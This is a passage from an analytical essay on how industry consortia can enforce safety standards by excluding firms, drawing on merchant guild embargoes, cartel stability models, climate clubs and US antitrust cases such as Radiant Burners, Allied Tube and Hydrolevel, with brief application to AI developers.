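Let *c* be the cost of meeting the standard, *p* the chance that the consortium detects a violation and punishes it, and *L* the exclusion loss. A firm that cares only about money complies when

*c* ≤ *pL*

The right-hand side is the loss the firm should expect if it breaks the standard. Both sides must cover the same period, so a yearly cost must be compared with a yearly loss.

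Suppose compliance costs a firm 10, exclusion would cost it 40, and there is an even chance that the consortium will catch and exclude it if it breaks the standard. The expected loss from breaking the standard is 20, so the firm complies. Then a new supplier offers a substitute for the members' service, and exclusion would cost the firm only 15. The expected loss falls to 7.5, which is less than the cost of compliance, so the firm breaks the standard.

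The consortium could get the firm to comply again by raising *p* to at least *c*/*L*, which has risen from 10/40, or 25 percent, to 10/15, or 67 percent. If the substitute improves further and *L* falls below 10, the firm will break the standard even when it is certain to be caught.

A consortium can have a low *p* even if it detects most violations. If it finds nine in ten violations but punishes only a third of those it finds, *p* is 0.3. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations found the trouble at Peach Bottom early, but no operator had reason to expect expulsion.

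Firms act on what they believe about *p* and *L*, which may be wrong, and in a good year they can easily discount a sanction that takes effect only in a crisis. The New York trust company in the earlier example, with $60 million in deposits, would have spent about $120,000 a year to raise its cash to 10 percent of deposits. If its managers expected a panic once in ten years, staying in the clearing house would save money as long as being outside during a panic cost more than $1.2 million. A run could easily do that much damage to a company of that size, yet most of the trusts left. Perhaps they thought panics were rarer than that, or doubted that the clearing house would help them anyway.

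### How one supplier can undo the sanction

The exclusion loss is what the firm still loses after it switches to its best substitute, so it depends on the best offer still open to the firm, however many other suppliers refuse.

Suppose ten suppliers offer a service that is worth 40 more to a firm than the usual price, and nine of them refuse to serve it. If the tenth has room for another customer and charges its usual price, the firm still gains the full 40 despite the boycott.

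This happens only if the tenth supplier is capable. If it can meet only half of the firm's needs, the loss might be about 20. It may also charge more because the firm has nowhere else to go. If it takes half of the 40, the firm again loses 20 and, with an even chance of punishment, is just willing to comply. Competition from a second willing supplier would remove most of that extra charge. New England's country banks could escape the Suffolk's terms once the Bank of Mutual Redemption offered them much the same service in the same city.

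So the harm from exclusion depended on the most lenient provider in note clearing, whereas with web certificates it depends on the strictest browser maker, because a website needs to work in every major browser.

### The member's choice

Members have a calculation of their own. Let *g* be the profit a member would make by serving the outsider, after subtracting any harm the dealing would do to the member itself, such as a derailed train. Let *q* be the chance that the other members find out and punish it, and *F* the cost of that punishment. The member keeps refusing only if

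*g* ≤ *qF*

This condition can conflict with the condition for the firm to comply. The more an outsider loses from being excluded, the more it will pay a member to supply it in secret. An outsider that stands to lose 40 would pay up to 40 above the usual price. If a member's ordinary profit on the sale is 5, it could earn as much as 45 by selling to the outsider. With a one-in-two chance of discovery, the punishment would have to cost the member at least 90 to deter the sale.

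Readmission makes it much easier to deter members from secretly supplying the outsider. If the outsider can return to good standing by spending 10 on compliance, it has no reason to pay more than 10 extra for secret supply. A member can then earn at most 15 by cheating, so a punishment of 30 is enough.

Punishment may also be costly for those who impose it. If members punish a firm that cheats by refusing to trade with it, each of them gives up some business and may be tempted to make an exception.

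### How merchant guilds enforced an embargo

Medieval merchants faced this problem when they traded abroad, where they depended on the local ruler for protection. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. The English merchants beat and robbed the Flemings in the town. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds made such places safer because they could threaten to withdraw their members' trade. Here the city had to meet a standard, and the merchants withheld the trade that its ruler taxed.

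Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains why a merchant could not do this alone. Trade grows with the number of merchants until the market is full. At that point the city loses almost nothing if one merchant leaves, and the ruler can save the cost of protecting him.

To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose that *x* merchants bring trade worth 200*x* − *x*² a year, which peaks at 10,000 when there are 100 merchants. The city taxes trade at 10 percent and spends 4 percent of the trade's value on protection, so at the peak it keeps 600 a year. Its ruler is impatient and values the income from all future years combined only as much as one year's income.

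- If the city stops protecting one merchant, it saves 4. If he alone stays away afterwards, trade falls to 9,999 and the city loses 0.06.
- If he persuades four friends to stay away too, the city loses 1.5, and cheating him still pays.
- If a guild gets all 100 to stay away, the city loses 600, far more than it saved.

In general, the threat of a complete embargo deters the city if *c* ≤ *γ*(*t* − *c*), where *c* is the cost of protection per unit of trade, *t* is the tax rate and *γ* is the weight the ruler gives to the future. For a ruler who is considering cheating everyone, this is the compliance inequality where punishment is certain and the exclusion loss is *γ*(*t* − *c*). In the example, 4 is less than 6, so the threat works.

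Announcing an embargo is not enough, because each merchant who keeps trading becomes more valuable to the city as others leave. Suppose the city cheats 50 merchants and saves 200. The other 50 would like to go on trading, and with so few left, it is just worth the city's while to protect them. They bring trade worth 7,500, three quarters of the original total. The city therefore loses 150, less than it saved by cheating, whereas a full embargo would have cost it 600. The city can also afford to offer embargo-breakers unusually good terms, so the guild in the model needs a way to punish its own members.

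Many guilds held a monopoly of retail trade in their home town and exemption from its tolls. A merchant who defied his guild could lose his share of these privileges, so they served as a bond for his good behaviour. Milgrom, North and Weingast similarly argue that a trader's reputation with a whole group can keep him honest towards each member, even if any two members rarely meet. If a merchant ignored a guild's ban, Flemish rules of 1240 barred him from selling, lodging or eating with the others. The rules also set a fine of 5 shillings for anyone who broke this ostracism.

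### What happened at Bruges

German merchants lacked such a hold over one another at first. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign merchants in Bruges moved their trade to Aardenburg in protest at their treatment. After two years of negotiation Bruges made a new agreement, but the city honoured it only towards the other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards. Any German merchant who came to Bruges could join the Germans' office there, and the office had no power over him once he went home. It could not stop other Germans from coming to trade during an embargo.

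The German towns had more success in 1284, when they stopped exporting grain and other food to Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. When Bremen would not take part, the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges on their own, and this time the city kept the agreements that followed.

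By 1358 the towns had organised themselves more tightly as the Hanseatic League, and they embargoed Bruges again. They threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, a league member, which refused them, and to Kampen, a non-member, which accepted. Bruges came to terms in 1360, so the trade through Kampen and other outside towns was evidently too small for it to hold out.

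This sequence fits the model well. The Germans' embargoes worked better as their power over their own members grew. But there are only a few cases, and the league's growing share of northern trade would have made its embargoes more painful even without that added power.

In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) model a guild that needs no power to punish merchants who break its embargoes. They assume that the guild first asks the city for compensation and calls an embargo only if the city refuses. They find that individual merchants then have their own reasons to stay away. The guild must still be able to limit its membership and act only when a city wrongs its members. They also show that Greif and his colleagues' case for a guild depends on how one counts what a city saves by withdrawing protection. If the city saves only the extra cost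 of protecting the merchants it cheats, merchants who retaliate individually can be as effective as a guild.

Demanding compensation is useful because it gives the offender a definite way to end the embargo. A promise to compensate is much weaker than payment. Genoa embargoed Tabriz in 1340 after its ruler confiscated Genoese goods, and lifted the embargo in 1344 when he promised to pay for them and to treat the merchants well. When the merchants returned, robbers killed many of them and took goods worth 200,000 lire. Genoa should have waited for the money and some proof of protection before lifting the embargo. A later ruler invited the Genoese and Venetians back, but they stayed away because he could not give the guarantees they wanted.

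Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, doubt that guild embargoes had much force. Most guilds were local and never traded abroad. An international trading centre typically had about half a dozen foreign guilds, which often fought one another over privileges, so a ruler who cheated one could go on trading with the rest. Foreign merchants did sometimes act together, as in Bruges in 1280. But Dessí and Ogilvie's objection is a strong reason to doubt that this was usual, since a guild that supplied a sixth of a city's trade could withhold only that sixth.

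Refusing was also much easier for some merchants than for others. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, a tariff of 10 percent instead of 5. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra charge. Because they had another market nearby, the traders gave up little by boycotting Sicily, so each had little reason to break the boycott.

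### Which groups stay together

A firm may also prefer to leave the consortium openly, or never to join. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) defines when a group will keep its members. It studies cartels whose members produce less to raise the price. Outsiders sell at the same higher price and produce as much as they like, so they always earn more than members. A safety consortium could have the same difficulty, since its members would pay for precautions while outsiders benefited from the public trust those precautions created.

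Let *M*(*k*) be a member's profit when the group has *k* members, and *O*(*k*) an outsider's profit. The group is *stable* if it passes two tests:

- No member gains by leaving: *O*(*k* − 1) ≤ *M*(*k*).
- No outsider gains by joining: *M*(*k* + 1) ≤ *O*(*k*).

A member that leaves can expect to earn less than outsiders earn now, because its departure shrinks the group and lowers the price. Some groups can therefore be stable even though outsiders earn more than members.

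The figures below work out one of their examples for an industry of five identical firms, with profits multiplied by 1,000.

| Members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 126 | 128 |
| 2 | 130 | 136 |
| 3 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 167 | – |

Only a group of three is stable. A member that left it would earn 136 instead of 137, and an outsider that joined would earn 149 instead of 151. All five firms would earn more in a group of five, 167 each, but any one of them could then leave and earn 177.

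D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable group always exists when the number of firms is finite, but it can be small. In their example, it has three members in any industry of four or more firms, so it would include 3 percent of the firms in an industry of 100. Their model assumes that firms are identical and either join or compete, and it leaves out penalties for outsiders.

Now suppose the group can penalize each outsider by withholding a service, which makes the outsider lose 11 and costs the members nothing. A firm that left the group of five would earn 166 instead of 177, less than the 167 it gets by staying. A loss of about 6 percent of an outsider's profit is therefore enough to keep everyone in. It is generous to assume that withholding the service costs the members nothing, and that a small group could inflict as large a loss as a big one.

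### Climate clubs

Countries face a similar problem with climate agreements, since each pays for its own emission cuts and all share the benefit. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, simulated an agreement that penalises countries for staying out. Members set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

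His model divides the world into 15 regions. He tried four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent, and looked for sets of members that no region or group of regions would gain by changing. This is a stricter test than that of d'Aspremont and colleagues, who consider only one firm joining or leaving at a time.

| Target carbon price per ton | Regions that join without a tariff | Regions that join with a tariff |
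|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | None | All 15 at 2 percent or more |
| $25 | None | 9 at 1 percent, all 15 at 2 percent or more |
| $50 | None | 13 at 6 percent |
| $100 | None | Fewer than 15 even at 10 percent |

His figures for the United States assume a carbon price of $25 and that all the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining, because its extra spending on emission cuts would exceed its benefit from a cooler climate. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. It would still bear the $8.2 billion loss, but it would avoid losing $15.6 billion to other countries' tariffs and would gain $36.7 billion, mainly from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

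In the compliance inequality, *c* is $8.2 billion, and the United States is certain to pay the penalty if it stays out. The $15.6 billion loss would therefore be enough to make it join, even if it earned nothing from charging tariffs.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of compliance rises steeply with the carbon price, while the damage from a given tariff stays the same. The penalty also weakens as regions drop out, because fewer are left to charge it. At medium tariff rates, the global average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. A consortium that sets a very demanding standard may likewise get less safety from the industry as a whole than it would by setting a moderate one.

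Nordhaus also started his model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no such penalty. Every run ended with no cooperation. Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020) attributes the weakness of both Kyoto and the 2015 Paris accord to voluntary arrangements that let countries benefit from others' efforts.

Nordhaus offers these simulations as an extended example, not a treaty proposal. He assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments change trade law to allow the tariffs. When he varied the assumed cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three, the results changed considerably, especially at the two higher carbon prices. The findings that cooperation fails without penalties and that small tariffs work at low carbon prices are therefore more reliable than the exact tariff needed at $50.

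A consortium of firms should find it harder than Nordhaus's club of countries to keep up a penalty of the same size, unless refusing to sell to outsiders also protects the firms from harm or wins them customers. A small tariff brings a net gain to the country that charges it, so the club's members profit from penalising outsiders, whereas a firm that refuses to sell loses the sale.

### Five conditions to check

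Before relying on exclusion in a particular industry, one can check whether these conditions hold.

1. The members control the service. Count the suppliers outside the group that could serve an excluded firm at once, and find out how much spare capacity they have. A single one may be enough to defeat the sanction, unless the firm needs every supplier, as a website needs every major browser.

2. Substitutes are weak. Estimate what the firm would lose after it had switched to the best alternative, including one that it could build for itself in a year or two. If the chance of punishment is one in four, this loss must be at least four times the cost of compliance.

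3. Violations are visible. Take the violations that eventually came to light and work out what share the group detected in time, then what share of those it punished. The product is a rough estimate of *p*, and probably too high, because some violations never come to light.

4. Refusing costs the members little. Compare the profit on an outsider's business, including any premium it would pay, with the penalty that a member could expect for serving it. Look at the member with the most to gain, since the others may not matter if it gives in.

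5. Readmission is credible. There should be written terms for return, a way to verify that the firm has met them, and examples of firms that came back.

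## How exclusion groups start, and when they become cartels

A new consortium usually controls nothing that a firm would miss. Its exclusion loss in the compliance inequality is then zero, so it cannot enforce any rule that costs firms money. The legal scholar Amitai Aviram points out the resulting paradox. Membership is worth nothing until firms follow the group's rules, but firms have no reason to follow them until membership is worth something.

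### Building on an existing service

Suppose a rule costs each of ten firms 10 a year, and membership is worth 2 a year to a firm for every other member. If all ten join, each gains 18, or 8 after the cost of the rule. But a firm that expects fewer than five others to join will stay out, so the group may never start. Now suppose the ten firms already share a service worth 12 a year to each of them. Because the service is worth more than the rule costs, the threat of losing it is enough to enforce the rule from the beginning.

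Aviram argues that successful private legal systems grow out of institutions that already benefit their members. They begin with a "core norm" that is easy to enforce, typically one that gives members a religious or social identity. Later they add "expansion norms", which set members' interests against one another and are harder to enforce. Each rule the group successfully enforces can increase what a member would lose by being expelled, which helps the group enforce the next rule.

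Aviram applies the argument to associations of companies that protect a shared computer network. Their rules cover things like who may connect and what members must tell one another, and he considers such rules hard to enforce. For example, a company that has just suffered an attack may not want its competitors to know. An association that already provides its members with something useful can take it away from a company that keeps quiet, but one set up only to enforce security rules has nothing to take away.

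Governments sometimes help these associations, for example by exempting them from competition law. Aviram warns that such help can create associations that are worth joining only because of the exemption. He would limit help to associations that are likely to be able to enforce their rules. One sign he would look for is that the association already does something its members value.

Most of the groups in earlier sections fit his account. New York's banks cleared cheques together before they supervised one another, and browser makers had millions of users before they disciplined certificate issuers. New England's country banks had no joint service of their own to build on, so the Bank of Mutual Redemption spent three years signing up shareholders before it could open. Getting such commitments in advance is another way to resolve the paradox, but it is slow.

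The nuclear operators' institute fits less well, because it had no established service of its own to withhold and relied on the operators' insurer and the federal regulator for sanctions. A new group can apparently rely on another body's sanctions, as long as that body is willing to impose them.

Aviram also warns that the group enforcing a rule, often the one that can do so most easily, may choose rules for the credit they bring. In what he calls *bias arbitrage*, a group addresses a risk that its members greatly overestimate and then takes credit when they feel safer. A safety consortium could therefore spend its effort on a frightening but unlikely accident and neglect a less dramatic but more likely one.

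### The argument that cooperation leads to collusion

A group of firms strong enough to enforce a safety rule may also be strong enough to enforce a price. Economists have debated this mainly in response to a proposal by some libertarians to replace police and courts with competing private protection agencies. If a customer of one agency accused a customer of another of theft, the agencies would have to fight or find an arbitrator. Supporters such as David Friedman expect them to arbitrate, because fighting is expensive.

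Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that agencies able to cooperate in this way could also collude. Cartels usually break down because members secretly undercut the agreed price or because new firms enter the market. Agencies that depend on one another for arbitration could prevent both by expelling members that undercut and refusing to deal with new firms.

Friedman replied that there would be too many agencies for collusion to work. Cowen answered in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* that there would then also be too many for them to punish any that ignored the arbitrators. He also explained that protection differs from groceries because a shopper doesn't care whether her supermarket is in a price war with its rivals, but she would avoid a protection agency whose decisions the other agencies ignored.

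Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, objected that members have different incentives to carry out the two kinds of punishment. Nobody has to force a merchant to avoid a known thief, because avoiding him is already in the merchant's interest. Caplan calls this a self-interested boycott. He calls a boycott of a firm that charges too little altruistic, because each member gives up profitable business for the good of the industry. A group might therefore be able to boycott thieves but not firms that undercut its prices.

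In Caplan's view, how far a group can go depends on how much its members need it. A bank that issues credit cards needs a network such as Visa, which owns the computers that process the payments and has persuaded millions of shops to accept the card. Visa could probably enforce even an altruistic boycott, while an economist with tenure might ignore a threat from the American Economic Association. Caplan considered bank clearing houses relatively weak, since a bank could go on taking savings and making loans without one. The experience of New York's trust companies supports him for ordinary years, but not for October 1907.

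*Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham, 2003) distinguishes agreements that are self-enforcing from those that are not. Suppose two firms each earn 10 when their products work together and 6 when they don't. Neither wants to abandon the common design, because it would lose 4. Now suppose they agree on a high price and again earn 10 each, but either could earn 14 by undercutting the other. Each is tempted to cheat, so the price agreement needs a punishment for cheating, while the agreement on a common design does not.

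### Barring newcomers is easier than fixing prices

In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) accept part of this reply. They had argued in 1999 that whatever helps a society to cooperate also helps it to form harmful cartels. They concede that fixing prices takes more organisation than arbitrating disputes, because price cuts are hard to see, every member is tempted to make them, and expelling members is costly.

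But they deny that arbitration is as simple as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. A network of agencies has to decide who belongs, who will arbitrate, which rules apply and what happens to a member that ignores a ruling. A network that can do this can also vote to keep out a new agency, which they call Young Guns, and forbid members to arbitrate with it. Young Guns must then either fight over every dispute, which is expensive, or keep backing down, which drives away its customers.

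Cowen and Sutter suggest several reasons why an existing member would refuse to settle quietly with Young Guns, even if it preferred that to a fight. The network could expel the member for settling, and the member's customers might leave for an agency that stood firm. The network could also stop hiring any arbitrator who worked for outsiders. Such work would be easier to detect than secret price cuts, because there are fewer arbitrators to watch.

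Cowen and Sutter's main real example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. In 1952 the association approved measures to punish colleges that paid their players. When they wrote about it, the association still limited players' compensation to tuition, room and board, although the largest sports programmes earned millions of dollars a year. A rival association existed but had not ended the limit.

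On the other side, Caplan and Stringham point to Visa and MasterCard, whose thousands of member banks shared a network and still competed hard for customers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because competition law may have kept the banks from agreeing on interest rates and fees, as Caplan had acknowledged ten years earlier. Caplan and Stringham also count the banks' desertion of the Suffolk in 1858 as proof that members can leave a group that treats them badly. Members can leave, but New England's country banks took more than thirty years to do it.

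The diamond trade is a better test of Caplan's distinction. New York's dealers readily avoided colleagues who did not pay their debts, but they would not shun Martin Rapaport merely for reducing their margins. This is only one case, and although the dealers' club had a tribunal and could expel members, it controlled only part of the supply of stones. A group that controlled more of it might have ruined him.

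Cowen and Sutter seem to be right that a group can keep out newcomers, and Caplan and Stringham seem to be right that it would have trouble holding up prices. A group must watch every sale its members make to hold up a price, but it may be able to keep out a newcomer just by not answering an application. The economist Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, also agreed partly with each side. He agreed with Caplan that there was room for optimism about the strength of network effects, but he thought collusion was a serious enough danger that private law should be subject to competition law.

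### Where safety standards fall

A safety standard can resemble a common design or a price agreement, depending on who benefits from the precaution. In the invented figures below, two firms each earn 8 when neither takes precautions, and a precaution costs a firm 3. In the third row, each firm's precaution strengthens public trust in the trade, which is worth 2 to each firm. In the last row, each firm's precaution prevents 4 in damage to its own plant and does nothing for the other firm.

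| Agreement | Each firm's profit if both keep it | Profit of a firm that alone breaks it | Gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common design | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| High price | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Precaution that strengthens trust in the trade | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Precaution that protects the firm's own plant | 9 | 8 | −1 |

A firm will protect its own plant without a consortium, though it may still want a common form for accident reports or a shared way of running tests, much as it wants compatible parts. A consortium matters most for precautions that mainly benefit other people, and every firm is tempted to cheat on those, as it would be in a price cartel. A group that can make its members take those precautions has already solved much of the problem that usually defeats a cartel, so Caplan and Stringham's reply is least reassuring about the standards that most need enforcement.

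Their reply still partly holds when members have their own reasons to avoid the offender. Replacing a worn wheel costs a railway money, so the rule about wheels needed enforcing, but other railways refused cars with worn wheels to protect their own trains. They had no such reason to refuse cars with old couplers. A consortium would have needed real power over its members to make them refuse those cars, and the members could have used that power for other purposes too.

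A group can make price-fixing harder by limiting the information its members exchange through it. Safety inspectors need to see test results and accident records, but seldom prices, customer lists or sales plans. If members never exchange that commercial information through the group, they will find it much harder to catch anyone who undercuts an agreed price, though they can still bar newcomers.

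### Raising rivals' costs

Members can also keep a newcomer out by writing a standard it cannot afford to meet. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this strategy in 1983 under the name *raising rivals' costs*. A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more and so lets the firm charge a higher price or sell more. The firm does not have to lose money first, as it would if it tried to ruin its rivals by selling below cost.

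Suppose a standard requires every firm to spend $5 million a year on tests and auditors, whatever its size. The product sells for $100 and costs $90 to make.

| | Large firm | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold per year | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Compliance cost per unit | $0.50 | $25 |
| Profit per unit before the standard | $10 | $10 |
| Profit per unit after the standard | $9.50 | a loss of $15 |

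The entrant would have to sell 500,000 units a year to break even. If it gives up, and the large firm can then raise its price by $1 without losing sales, the large firm takes in another $10 million a year, twice what it spends on compliance. It would gain from the standard even if the tests made nobody safer. Critics suspect large AI developers of supporting safety standards for this reason.

Aviram describes a related tactic, in which a firm refuses to share information because refusing harms its rivals more than it harms the firm. If members of a safety consortium keep their accident reports from outsiders, the outsiders may repeat the same mistakes and harm their own customers.

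### Signs of a protective standard

A standard can be costly for small firms without being a pretext. Suppose every firm in the example, whatever its size, has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and the tests prevent it. The entrant's $5 million of tests then prevents $10 million of expected harm, so the entrant should have to pay for them. But if the harm grows with sales, the entrant's tests prevent only $200,000 of expected harm, and the same rule looks much more like a barrier. A consortium that mainly wanted safety would then ask less of the entrant or help pay for its tests.

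The New York Clearing House's 1903 reserve rule passes this check fairly well. It required trust companies to hold reserves equal to a percentage of their deposits, so the burden was about the same for large and small companies. The deposits required by the Suffolk Bank pass less well, because they took up a larger share of a country bank's capital than of a big Boston bank's.

A protective group admits any firm that meets the standard, on the same terms as everyone else and within a reasonable time. A group may promise this in its written rules but leave applications unanswered for years, so it helps to count how many newcomers have applied and how many got in. It also helps to check whether the founding members had to pass the same test, and whether the group has ever excluded one of them. Chrome's removal of Symantec's certificates is fairly reassuring in this respect, despite the long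 delay.

Newcomers also need to know what the test is. Anyone could check a railway inspector's ruling on a wheel flange, but not a film censor's ruling on a comedy. A group may have good reason to hide a test's exact questions, so that firms cannot prepare for those alone. It has much less reason to hide what the test measures, what the pass mark is, or why it refused a firm.

Judges who don't compete with the applicant should decide whether it has passed, and the group's members should not be able to tell them how to rule. Cowen and Sutter imagine a network that makes newcomers accept one of its own arbitrators, whom it has told to rule in its favour. Fixed terms and guaranteed pay for the judges would help, as would a right of appeal to a body the members do not appoint. Google falls short here because it competes with some of the issuers it judges, even if its reasons for particular removals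 were good.

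## What competition law allows

If a consortium shuts out a firm, the firm can ask a court to decide whether the standard was a pretext. In the United States it would normally sue under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. A firm may generally decide whom to serve, although Section 2 limits what a monopolist can do. Competitors can make an illegal agreement without signing anything, and a court may infer one from how they behave.

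### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Almost every contract restrains trade a little, because a buyer who promises an order to one supplier can't give the same order to another. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints, and have two main ways of identifying them.

Under the *per se rule*, a court finds an agreement illegal because of its type, without asking what it did to the market or why the firms made it. The rule covers agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or limit output. Under the *rule of reason*, the court weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps for doing this. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also helped competition. If they do,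 the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Which test a court applies depends largely on whether the restraint supports some wider cooperation. The National Collegiate Athletic Association once limited how many football games its colleges could show on television. A limit on output normally falls under the per se rule, but in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) the Supreme Court used the rule of reason, because colleges cannot run a league without some common rules. The Court still struck down the television limit.

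A plaintiff who wins collects three times its losses plus legal fees, and can collect the full amount from any one member of the group. If exclusion cost an outsider $40 million in profit, the members would owe it $120 million plus legal fees. The Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations as crimes.

### Boycotts before the Supreme Court

In competition law, a *group boycott* is an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with another firm. The Supreme Court was very hostile to boycotts in the mid-twentieth century but has since become more selective about which ones it condemns.

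In the 1930s, the dressmakers of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, which copyright law did not protect, so they refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. The guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke its rules. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, over half of them only because the guild had threatened to cut off their supplies. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the boycott, and said that the guild could not have justified it even if copying had been illegal. The Court described the system of inspections, tribunals and fines that had made the boycott effective as an "extra-governmental agency" that had taken over the work of the legislature and the courts.

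The next case involved a safety test run by the American Gas Association, which gave a seal of approval to gas burners that passed. It twice refused the seal to a burner made by Radiant Burners, and gas companies would not supply gas for it. Radiant sued, claiming that its burner was safer than some approved ones, that the tests followed no objective standard and that its competitors had influenced them. The lower courts dismissed the suit because they saw no harm to the public. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court revived it, holding that the alleged conspiracy to refuse gas would be illegal per se if proved.

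The Court ruled on the complaint alone, so it never decided whether the burner was safe or the tests were biased. *Radiant Burners* is therefore weaker authority against an honest safety test than it first appears. Still, the gas companies' seal of approval was not enough to get the case dismissed.

Harold Silver, the outsider in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), was a Dallas securities dealer who relied on private telephone lines to the exchange's member firms. The exchange first approved the lines, then ordered its members to disconnect them and would not tell Silver why. Federal law made the exchange responsible for policing its members, much as FINRA polices stockbrokers today. The Supreme Court accepted that this role could justify some boycotts that would otherwise be illegal, but only as far as self-regulation required. The exchange lost because it had given Silver no notice,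 explanation or hearing, so nobody could tell whether it had a good reason.

The Court narrowed the per se rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A wholesale cooperative owned by about a hundred office-supply shops expelled one of them, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy supplies from the cooperative at the members' price, but it lost its share of the profits. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. It also held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

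*Northwest* creates a problem for any consortium that wants to enforce a costly standard. By the compliance inequality, firms will follow such a standard only if exclusion would cause them a large loss, and the members can usually cause one only if they control a bottleneck service. But controlling such a service also makes a court more likely to apply the per se rule to a boycott. Pacific's expulsion from the stationers' cooperative was probably lawful largely because Pacific could carry on without it.

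The members' reasons for refusing matter too. A railway that rejected a cracked wheel was protecting its own train, and a court could easily see the joint rule on wheels as part of running a connected network. Courts also reserve the per se rule mainly for boycotts in which firms with market power refuse to deal with suppliers or customers to stop them from doing business with a competitor, according to *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The dentists in that case had jointly withheld X-rays from insurers, which was not a boycott of that kind, so the Court did not apply the per se rule, though it still ruled against them.

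### Safety as a defence

Courts applying the rule of reason count benefits to competition, and greater public safety is not automatically one of them. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition was good for the public. An industry that believes competition is making its products dangerous has to take the matter to Congress.

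A consortium can still defend a safety standard if it improves competition. Most people cannot tell whether a gas burner is safe by looking at it. A reliable seal of approval lets them compare burners and may persuade more of them to buy one, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. The argument is weaker when the people at risk are not the customers. A buyer may be happy with a product that endangers strangers, so a rule that protects the strangers may not improve competition for the buyer.

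Members with a commercial interest can also take over a standard. The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. Before a 1980 vote on whether to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring, the makers of steel pipe recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal, at a cost of more than $100,000. They told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a maker of plastic pipe $3.8 million, to be tripled under competition law, for the sales it lost because the association had not approved its product.

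Competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt a rival. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel pipe for wiring, argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation. But in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the freedom to lobby did not cover packing the meeting of a private association whose members had money at stake. The Court was friendlier to private standards based on expert judgment and adopted through procedures that keep interested members from biasing the result. A consortium of AI developers would find it hard to meet these conditions if its members supplied most of the experts.

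### Protection for standards bodies

Even the organisation that publishes a standard can be liable. ASME, the engineering society, writes safety codes for boilers. One of its volunteers, an executive at a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device, helped draft a letter asking ASME about a feature of a competitor's device. The chairman of the responsible subcommittee, who worked for a different company, prepared a reply that cast doubt on the device's safety. ASME sent the reply, and the executive's company used it to win customers from the competitor. The Supreme Court held ASME liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), although it had gained nothing from the scheme.

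Congress later gave standards bodies some protection by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Since 2004, courts have had to judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it pays only actual damages when it loses a case, rather than triple. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal and decisions by consensus.

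The law protects a standards body when it develops voluntary standards. It does not protect the firms that take part in the body, or cover punishing firms that ignore the standards. The body that writes a consortium's safety tests might therefore qualify for protection, but developers that refused to serve a firm for failing those tests would not.

### European law

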